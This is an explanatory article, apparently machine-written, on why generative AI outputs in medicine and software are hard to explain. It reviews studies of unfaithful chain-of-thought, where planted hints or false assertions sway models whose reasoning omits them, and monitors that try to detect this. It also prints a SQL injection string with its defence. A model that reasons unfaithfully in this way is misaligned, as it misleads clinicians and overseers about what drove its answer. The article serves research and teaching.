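# Explaining the outputs of generative AI in medicine and safety-critical software

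## Why is it hard to say what made a generative model produce an output?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, code or images in response to a request. The most widely used are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text one small piece at a time. Doctors and pharmacists ask them clinical questions. Programmers use them to write software, some of which goes into products whose failure can injure people. A doctor may later have to account for a model's output to a patient, for example, or a manufacturer may have to account for it to a safety authority after an accident.

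Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to account for automated decisions. Its older methods deal mostly with programs that predict a number or sort things into classes, such as X-rays into normal and abnormal, and they identify which features of the input influenced the result. Language models complicate this because they supply reasons as fluently as they give answers, so an explanation always seems to be available. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, warns that an answer does not explain why the model gave it. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, similarly distinguishes the conclusion a model reaches from the process that leads to it. According to the review, most evaluations measure only the conclusion, often with questions from medical licensing examinations.

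### How a language model produces an answer

The software first splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a long drug name may become several tokens. It then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, multiplying them by weights. Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use, and large models have billions of them.

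Training starts with an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. *Critique of impure reason* describes the preference step as follows: a small separate model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights towards answers that score well. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and no weight is labelled with its purpose.

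When someone uses the model, the arithmetic ends in a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Suppose the text so far is "The patient should start". For simplicity, assume that each drug name is a single token and that only three tokens have scores high enough to matter, with amoxicillin at 2.0, doxycycline at 1.6 and a third drug at −1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 58%, 39% and 3%. At 0.5, they are 69%, 31% and 0.2%. At zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. A reader who sees only the word "amoxicillin"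 cannot tell whether its probability was 58% or 99.9%.

Current systems add a lot of text between the question and the answer. Many models first write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning. They produce it token by token, just as they produce the answer, and it becomes input for everything after it. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's developer guide from its GPT-5.5 generation, gives the usual length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Other software may search a patient's record, a set of guidelines or a code library and paste passages into the prompt. The model can also write a request to a tool, such as a dose calculator, and the result is added to the input as more text. By the time the model writes "amoxicillin", its input may include standing instructions from the provider, the doctor's question, pages of retrieved text and thousands of words of its own. Any of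 this text can affect the probability of the next token.

### A wrong drug and an unsafe query

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant built on a language model what to prescribe for a 72-year-old woman with mild pneumonia. The assistant recommends amoxicillin and correctly adds that this is a usual first choice for mild pneumonia caught outside hospital. But amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a letter from another hospital records that she once had a life-threatening allergic reaction to penicillin.

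Now imagine a programmer at the same hospital who asks a model for a function that looks up patients by surname. The model writes code that builds the database query by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"`

The function works in every ordinary test, but an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` into the surname box. The database then receives a condition that is true of every row and returns every patient. Programmers call this SQL injection. The standard defence is to write a placeholder, `WHERE surname = ?`, and send the surname separately, so that the database treats it as data, not as part of the command.

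Either fault could have come about in several ways.

| Possible cause | The amoxicillin recommendation | The database query |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Medical texts pair pneumonia with amoxicillin far more often than they discuss exceptions | Tutorials and old public code often build queries by joining text |
| Prompt | The doctor left out the allergy, or mentioned that a colleague favoured amoxicillin | The programmer asked for the shortest possible function, or the rest of the file already joined text |
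| Retrieved text | The search missed the hospital letter, or returned an outdated guideline | The search returned an old forum answer with the unsafe pattern |
| Internal computation | The letter was in the prompt but had too little effect on the scores | Nothing in the computation connected the surname with input from strangers |
| Chance in sampling | The probabilities were 58% and 39%, and the draw fell on amoxicillin | A quotation mark and a placeholder were both likely after `surname =`, and the draw fell on the quotation mark |

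The medical column is plausible. *Managing generative-AI health information resilience* observes that a chatbot can seem to give individual advice by repeating a user's details, even when it lacks the patient's full history or drug interactions, and that the passages it retrieves may be irrelevant, outdated or not valid in the patient's country. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review about correcting allergy records, warns that language models are especially likely to fabricate content when the record is sparse. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* tested four models of the GPT-4 generation on critically ill patients. The models matched drugs with doses and routes correctly but did not consistently assess the particular case, and many of their recommendations were life-threatening. Those models are now old, but they made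 the same error as in the amoxicillin example, where advice that suits the disease endangers the patient.

Every row of the table ends in the same text on the screen, so nobody can tell from the output alone which of these very different histories produced it. This matters in practice because each history calls for a different repair. If the search missed the letter, the hospital should fix the search. If the letter reached the model and made no difference, a better search won't help, and the hospital needs another model or a separate allergy check. Running the model again might produce a correct answer by chance, which would hide the fault without fixing it.

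### Reasons, causes and records

The amoxicillin recommendation came with a justification. A justification is reasons or evidence that support an output, whether or not they influenced the model. "Amoxicillin is a usual first choice for mild pneumonia" is a justification, though a bad one for this patient. A causal explanation is an account of what in the input, the model or its training made the model produce this output, such as "The search did not return the allergy letter; with the letter in the prompt, the model recommends doxycycline in 98 runs out of 100."

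A good output can also have a bad cause. Suppose the model had recommended doxycycline, which was safe for this woman, only because it came first in a retrieved list. A pharmacist could justify the choice, but the next patient would still be at risk if the list came back in a different order.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what actually drove the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as a study of antibiotic dosing in kidney failure shows. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three dosing cases to the free versions of six chat products between July and September 2025, and asked for an explanation of each answer. One case concerned a two-year-old weighing 10 kg on continuous dialysis. In one run, Claude correctly worked out how fast the dialysis machine would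 clear the drug and applied suitable equations to a published model of the drug's behaviour. It then recommended 320–400 mg a day without showing how it got from the equations to the dose. The literature supports 800–1,200 mg a day for a child of that weight. Claude also misstated its own dose per kilogram per hour by a factor of ten. The equations make the answer look rigorous to a hurried reader, but they cannot fully explain the dose because it does not follow from them.

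Asking a generative model why it produced an output may not reveal the cause. In the same study, a product sometimes changed its recommendation when the investigators asked how it had reached it. A request for reasons makes the model generate new text token by token, with the first answer now part of the input, so the explanation is a second output that also needs explaining. Experiments have tested whether reasoning written before the answer is a better guide to what produced it.

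Traceability is the ability to follow documented links from an output back to its sources, requirements, model version and reviewers. For the database query, that could mean a log of the programmer's request, the files the model received, the exact model version, the requirement the function serves and the colleague who approved the code. Such a log records the inputs and the output but doesn't show which inputs influenced the output.

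Different people need different things from this list. The doctor has only a few minutes to decide. She needs the facts about the patient that the assistant received, and a justification she can check against the patient in front of her. If the allergy is missing from those facts, she has found the problem without needing to know how the model works. The patient needs a justification in plain words, the alternatives, and someone who will take responsibility for the choice. Herrera suggests that metaphors or analogies may serve patients best. That may be true, but an analogy only makes an explanation more plausible, and patients are the least able to notice when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

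A programmer can see that the query is unsafe without knowing why the model wrote it, so to repair that one function she only needs to know whether the code can be justified. To make the next two hundred queries safe, she needs a causal explanation, so that she knows whether to change her instructions, the example files or the model. An accident investigator most needs a faithful causal explanation, because a plausible one that names the wrong cause leaves the hazard in place. But traceability has to come first, because investigators can't test a hypothesis about inputs that no one kept. According to Herrera, regulators want formal justification and auditability, which is close to traceability; they also ask for validation, meaning evidence from tests or clinical studies that a system performs well enough for its intended use. The law on what makers must explain differs by country and kind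 of product.

### An output that anyone can recompute

Hospitals have long used automated advice that is easy to explain. A conventional allergy alert follows a rule that shows a warning if the patient's allergy list contains penicillin and the doctor orders a drug of the penicillin class. When the warning fails to appear, anyone who can read the rule can find the cause in minutes by checking these two conditions. The allergy may be missing from the list, or the pharmacy table may put the ordered drug, such as amoxicillin, in the wrong class.

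A small risk score is nearly as easy to inspect. Doctors often grade pneumonia with CURB-65, which gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The woman in the example is 72 and has none of the other signs, so she scores 1. Her age fully explains why she does not score 0, and anyone can confirm by hand that she would have scored 0 at 64.

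None of this makes the rule or the score right. Someone chose 65 as the cut-off, and one could argue for 70. But people can debate whether the score is justified without disputing what produced it, because that is already known. With a language model, the two questions are hard to separate because there is no short answer to what produced the output.

### Too much arithmetic and too many causes

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every multiplication that led to "amoxicillin". That record would be a complete causal history, but it would be useless to a human reader. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, has 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion of them for any one token, which means roughly 44 billion arithmetic operations per token and 44 trillion for a thousand-token answer. The weights also don't each stand for something a doctor can name, as the numbers in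 CURB-65 do. What the model has learned about penicillin is spread over many weights, each of which also takes part in computations about other subjects.

Herrera, drawing on the philosopher Florian Boge, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Opacity of training comes from complicated data preparation and undocumented choices, and developers could reduce much of it by keeping and publishing better records. Opacity of representation comes from the way neural networks encode what they have learned, and Boge thinks it can't be reduced. Researchers who trace computations inside models, with some success, could challenge that view, but it fairly describes the position of a hospital or software team trying to explain a particular recommendation today.

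Even if the arithmetic were readable, a second problem would remain, because an output can have several causes that are each sufficient. Suppose a retrieved guideline recommends amoxicillin, and the model's training would have led it to recommend amoxicillin anyway. The obvious check is a perturbation test, which changes the input to see whether the output changes. Removing the guideline doesn't change the recommendation. Neither does keeping the guideline and using a model with different training. Tested one at a time, neither factor seems to matter, although together they account for the result. Philosophers call this overdetermination and usually illustrate it with a victim hit by two fatal bullets at once.

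Testing factors in combination avoids the problem but takes many more runs. Ten candidate factors, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and each combination must be run many times because the model draws its tokens at random. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting that a change lowers the chance of amoxicillin from 58% to 48% takes nearly 400 runs with the change and as many without it.

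### Different answers to the same request

A model's answers can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which should remove the random draws that explain most of the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the company's engineers sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further differences followed.

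A model can give different outputs for the same request because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. How busy the server is therefore alters the last digits of the scores, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Engineers commonly blame the parallel hardware, whose parts finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this cannot be the main reason, since the same multiplication on the same chip gave the same result, to the last bit, 1,000 times in a row.

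Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the probabilities themselves, using four open models on several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The probabilities are therefore least stable when more than one continuation is plausible, which is also when someone would most like to know why the model produced one rather than another.

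Whether the variation matters depends on the task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, gave a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that the effect is larger for models that write long chains of thought, because an early difference has more text in which to grow. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) got between 6 and 11 distinct versions of a program from Claude Opus 4.6 in each experiment at temperature zero, but all were correct and differed only in variable names, layout and comments. Hambrick and colleagues found differences of substance in dosing answers. They gave the same product the same case three times in fresh browser sessions, at the product's own settings, and the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by 0 to 1,000%. The average was 50% for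 OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, and 469% for ChatGPT. Some of these products run a new search for sources each time, so random sampling may not explain the whole spread.

Operators can remove the rounding effect by using software that always adds in the same order. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions of such software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. But only whoever runs the server can make this change, and customers of the leading models have been losing even the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the related sampling settings. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces an error message from a model that accepts only the default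 temperature of 1.

When a model's output is partly random, repeated testing can help an investigator understand why it recommends amoxicillin in, say, 58% of runs. But why it recommended amoxicillin to a particular patient may depend on a random draw that nobody recorded. If a new run recommends doxycycline instead, that proves nothing about the original run.

### What providers keep back

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that outsiders cannot access their weights. A hospital that uses one can study its inputs and outputs but cannot record the calculations between them. Often it cannot see the model's output probabilities either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that only a fraction of public services return them.

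Providers also withhold the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on the newest models the field is empty unless they do. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the conversation continues. Several models may refuse requests to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only to customers who opt in. A doctor who reads such a summary may therefore not learn what produced the output, because the summary may omit part of the reasoning and the reasoning may omit something that influenced the model.

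The system behind a model's name can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers replied that they could not share details. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be stable. The method works only on services that reveal token probabilities, so these counts are a poor guide to how often closed models change, but they show that public weights do not guarantee a constant service. A provider can also alter the output without changing the weights, by adjusting the temperature, penalising repetition or adding a default instruction. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists all three among the undocumented choices of honest providers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*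 (2026) found that the configuration behind one unchanged model name drifted and rotated through many distinct states while the provider regarded it as the same model.

Even the provider may struggle to identify the effect of its own changes. In April 2026 Anthropic published an account of complaints about Claude Code, its programming product, and of the three changes that caused them. One was an instruction to write less, which made the code worse in combination with other changes to the prompt. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a general, patchy decline. The company began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problem through its own use of the product or its tests. An outside investigator who takes up the amoxicillin case six months later would have no access to the provider's records,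 and the system that produced the output may no longer exist.

### Errors that build up over many steps

More and more outputs come from agents, systems in which a model plans, calls tools, reads the results and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, an agent would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent. Agents run tests and correct some of their mistakes, but any that remain become part of the input to every later step, where nothing distinguishes them from facts.

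Suppose the database query came from an agent working in many steps instead of from a single request. At step 4, the agent opens a file containing a function called `clean_input`, which only strips spaces, and writes a note that the program already cleans user input. At step 31, it builds the query by joining text, and its comment in the code gives the earlier cleaning as the reason. That comment could be a faithful account of step 31, but the agent made the mistake at step 4, in a note that the programmer may never have seen.

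*Critique of impure reason* describes medical systems that give separate agents separate jobs, such as summarising the patient's record and supporting the treatment decision. If the letter recording a patient's penicillin allergy is still at another hospital, the summarising agent may find no entry under allergies and write "no known allergies". The treatment agent then reasons correctly from that line and recommends amoxicillin.

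## Does a medical model's written reasoning show how it reached its recommendation?

A doctor who wonders why an AI assistant recommended amoxicillin will often have only its written reasoning to consult. The model writes this chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. The question, the retrieved text and the model's training can also influence the answer, and the chain of thought may misrepresent or omit their effects.

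Many researchers assume that a model's chain of thought reflects its actual computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify them from excerpts. By this classification, 217 of the papers had a method or safety argument that would fail if the assumption were false. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%), though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

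### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues require a chain to identify the important causes of the output and describe correctly how they led to it, but not to record all of the model's arithmetic. They break this requirement down into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. For example, suppose the assistant had found the hospital letter and recommended doxycycline, with this reasoning: "The patient has mild pneumonia. A letter records a life-threatening reaction to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so doxycycline is a safer choice."

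Causal relevance means each step affects the conclusion. If someone changed the second sentence to "The patient has no allergies" and the model still recommended doxycycline, that step was irrelevant. Causal dependence means the conclusion comes from the reasoning. This condition fails if the model picked doxycycline because it came first in a retrieved list, then wrote a justification. Completeness means the chain includes every important cause, so if the order of the list affected the choice, the chain must mention it. Soundness means the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as correctly classing amoxicillin as a penicillin.

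Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. A model can reach a wrong answer through bad reasoning, and a chain of thought that reproduced that reasoning exactly would be faithful. An accident investigator would want that record. Barez and colleagues accept for this reason that soundness is "not a strict requirement", yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

Completeness is the hardest condition to check because nobody has a full list of what caused the model's recommendation. Experimenters therefore add a cause themselves and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

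### Planted hints

In a hint test, experimenters add something to a question that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was a cause, and they can check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose right answer was always A. The models then often chose A on the real question, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across the kinds of bias the study tested. Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the models' written reasoning and found that models often gave the same answer with a step missing. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions for newer models that write long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

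Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." to each question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, although the software that counted mentions looked for set phrases and may have missed subtle mentions.

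An explanation that argues on clinical grounds for a false answer and omits the hint is harder to defend than following the hint, because a model could take a line that states the correct answer as information from the user. However, when Afolabi and colleagues ran their own version of Turpin's test, in which the right answer to every sample question was B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Newer models may resist this pattern better, or the MedQA questions may be too easy to reveal the weakness.

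Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) reported the largest and most recent medical hint test in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They tested three models on 8,627 questions: a small open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b, and the closed model GPT-5.4 (March 2026). They added one misleading sentence to the end of each question. In some runs it was a made-up clinical claim that favoured a wrong option, and in others it only asserted that the wrong option was correct. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they checked whether the model's text mentioned the added sentence.

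| Model | Chose the false option after a made-up claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Final answer mentioned the claim | Final answer mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

A bare assertion misled the models more often than made-up evidence did, and their final answers mentioned it less. An assertion attributed to an authority increased how often GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for one attributed to the patient.

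The chains of the two open models mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, much more often than their final answers did. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same check on GPT-5.4, because the company withholds its chain. If the final answer doesn't mention the added sentence, a doctor who sees only that answer cannot easily tell whether the model adopted the claim. Models adopted bare assertions in 61% to 88% of the cases where the answer did not mention them, but adopted unmentioned made-up claims in only 2% to 15% of cases.

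Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, read either the hidden reasoning chain or the final answer and flag decisions influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a 5% false-alarm rate on clean answers, it caught 46% of misled decisions when reading the gpt-oss-120b chain, but at most 18% when reading final answers. These figures rose to 78% and 32% after the researchers gave it a description of the typical signs of a misled chain. They based that description on the same data, so the higher figures are probably optimistic.

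Comparing Chen's 25% and 39% with these later results can't establish that chains have become more faithful, because the rates depend heavily on how researchers count. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods of detecting acknowledgement to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share counted as faithful was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on the method, and for one model the results differed by 30.6 percentage points. The studies also differ in which cases they include. Linzmayer and Elhadad's rates include cases where the model mentioned the misleading sentence and rejected it, whereas most hint tests count only cases where the model followed the hint.

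### Does an omitted hint make a chain unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's computation runs in many parts at once, while a chain of thought is a short, sequential text, so it has to leave things out. The steps it does include may still have led to the answer. The disagreement is partly about the definition of faithfulness, because Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete. But Zaman and Srivastava also ran experiments, mostly on small open models answering general-knowledge questions.

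One experiment took chains of thought that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so these chains were influencing the answers even though they omitted the hint.

Another experiment measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the chain. Let x be the question without the hint, c the chain that the model writes for it, and c_h a chain that it writes when the hint is present but that does not mention the hint. The researchers attached each chain to the question without the hint and compared the probability p of the hinted answer:

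indirect effect = average of [ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]

Neither term includes the hint, so any difference between them must come from the text of the chain of thought. When the hint was "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" or similar, the effect was reliably above zero for every small model on every set of questions.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same thing in medicine. They took 40 chains in which the small DeepSeek model had adopted a false answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each chain at every fourth sentence, attached the part before the cut to the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model answer 30 times. The false answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the chain when the misleading sentence was a made-up clinical claim, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The researchers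 had no comparable chains from questions without a misleading sentence, so the later rise may only reflect a model's usual tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

These experiments suggest that the chain of thought isn't written only for show, but it can still be a poor explanation for a doctor. If an unsupported assertion in the record leads the model to recommend amoxicillin, it may do so by slanting a series of clinical arguments in the chain. The doctor could read every argument without learning about the assertion, which is what she would need to correct.

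Zaman and Srivastava's remaining argument rests on repeated sampling. They generated 128 chains per question and asked how likely it was that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If n chains led to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the probability is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one small model with the professor hint, it reached about 90% with 16 chains. The researchers infer that many single chains omit the hint only because they are short. But this measure rises quickly even when mentions are rare. If 10 chains in 100 mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among 16 is 84%, and a doctor normally reads one chain. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more chains hardly helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast between kinds of hint as evidence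 for their view, but if almost no chain mentions a hint, a sample of 16 will rarely include one that does, whatever the reason.

Their data are also weakened by the model they used to detect mentions, which had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Most of the mentions it flagged were false, and it missed most of the real ones. When they repeated the three-dots experiment on chains that contained none of the hint's words, the result held.

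### Removing the findings that a model cites

Other medical studies have removed the facts that an explanation relies on to test whether those facts affected the answer. Afolabi and colleagues had each model give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted passage at a time with the word "REDACTED" and ran the model again. Redacting the quoted passage changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

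The researchers redacted findings from the question, not from the model's written reasoning, and the model wrote new reasoning for each altered question. The experiment therefore shows how often the answer depended on a particular quoted finding, but not whether the original written step influenced the original answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that redactions rescued wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones, which they see as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But they calculated the two rates on very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly before redaction, so its rescue rate is based on only eight questions. After redaction, its accuracy fell by two percentage points, and the other models' accuracy also fell.

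Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, such as "cardiac anomalies", and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the model's original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that right answers can come from shortcuts that the model afterwards justifies in plausible clinical language.

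The result could have a more innocent explanation, because several findings often support a right answer and removing one may not change it. For example, if the odds against a disease start at 10 to 1 and each of four independent findings multiplies the odds in its favour by 5, the final odds are 62.5 to 1 in favour. Without any one of the findings, they are still 12.5 to 1 in favour, so a model that weighed all four perfectly would score zero on this test. In a harder case with the same starting odds but only two such findings, the final odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour, and removing either finding makes them 2 to 1 against, so the same model would score 100%.

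Several of the study's results fit this reading. Scores rose with question difficulty. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. Scores were also lower where a model answered more consistently, as one would expect if strong evidence made the answer harder to change. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a removal may leave redundant clues in place.

Chance may also explain some of the gap. If the removals had no effect on a model, and each run had a 95% chance of producing one answer and a 5% chance of producing another, two runs would still differ 9.5% of the time. With a 70% to 30% split, they would differ 42% of the time. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, so random variation alone could give wrong answers a higher score. The study's worked example gives a reason to suspect this, because it counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as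 a cause on the grounds that the answer changed after its removal, although the case as printed never includes the term.

The paradox is therefore poor evidence that models reach right answers for wrong reasons. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions, rerun the unedited questions as a control, and remove findings in combination. They could also remove a single fact that should decide the recommendation by itself. In the pneumonia case, only the letter reporting the penicillin allergy gives a reason to avoid amoxicillin. If a model cites the allergy as its reason for avoiding the drug but still avoids it after the letter is removed, redundant information in the record can't explain the result.

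### Reasoning that misses a changed fact

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical facts and checked whether the models' written reasoning changed to match. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions, using 30 kinds of edit, 13 to the question and 17 to the chain of reasoning. Their main measure, the chain-decoupling rate, uses edits to the question that reverse its severity, negate a clinical phrase, or change the patient's age or sex. The model then answers the edited question, and the rate is the share of cases in which the new chain does not reflect the edit and the answer stays the same.

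The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that can follow a rapid climb. It correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude for years. In its new chain, the model began by saying that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the treatment for the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again. The case counts as decoupled because the chain did not reflect the edit and the answer did not change.

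The average rate was 72.9%. It covers only the 11 open models, because the researchers did not store the chains of the three closed ones. From the figures they give, the four possible outcomes divide as follows:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The meaning of the 72.9% depends on whether the answers should have changed. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the models can be faulted only for what their chains left out. That case is weaker than it appears from the 72.9%, because a good explanation need not mention a change of age that makes no difference to the right treatment. Even Barez and colleagues' completeness condition covers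 only important causes. The mountain sickness chain is more troubling because it contradicts the question it is supposed to answer, but the rate counts it the same as a chain that omits an irrelevant detail.

To check that their result did not depend on exact wording, Xu and colleagues also used a language model that judged by meaning, which gave a rate of 74.3%. But neither method can detect when a model took the new fact into account without writing about it. They acknowledge this and rely on two other tests to support their conclusion.

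In one test, researchers cut the model's chain of written reasoning short, deleted or reordered its steps, changed a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence, and then let the model continue. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. In a second test, they told nine open models to answer without written reasoning, and the typical model did as well as before. These results show that the models could usually answer without an intact chain. They do not rule out that an intact chain influenced the answer, because the model could still see the question and solve it another way. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that language models often have several routes to the same answer, and that when researchers block one, the model can use another.

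Xu and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the model's final choice. They call it "unfaithful" if it also misdescribes what did drive the choice, and they do not claim to have shown unfaithfulness. A decorative chain can still be useful to a doctor, who can check its facts and spot a missing allergy whether or not the model relied on the chain.

### When a model needs its written steps

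All these medical tests used multiple-choice questions, which may be poorly suited to testing whether written reasoning is faithful. A model that has learned that acetazolamide prevents mountain sickness can recall the answer without working it out. Written steps can even lower accuracy. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical text, such as extracting information from patient records. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall score of 82 of the models (86.3%), although stronger models lost less. The study measured accuracy, not faithfulness, but it suggests that many clinical tasks do not depend on a written chain of reasoning, which would help explain why researchers can damage the chain without changing the answer.

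On harder problems, the model may have to write down intermediate results in order to use them later. Barez and colleagues discuss this as one of the main alternatives to their own view. If the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, those steps help cause the answer, and it should be harder for the model to get there by a hidden route. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. The higher scores on hard questions in Bolla and colleagues' study also support this alternative, but only weakly, because just 23 questions were hard and redundancy could explain the trend equally well.

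Drug dosing would be a good test of this idea, because a dose for a child on dialysis takes several calculations. But a difficult task doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning will show how the model reached its answer. In the study by Hambrick and colleagues described earlier, Claude set out suitable equations and then gave a dose that did not follow from them. Even for simple addition, researchers found that a model's description of its method differed from the method it used.

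### Newer models and real patient records

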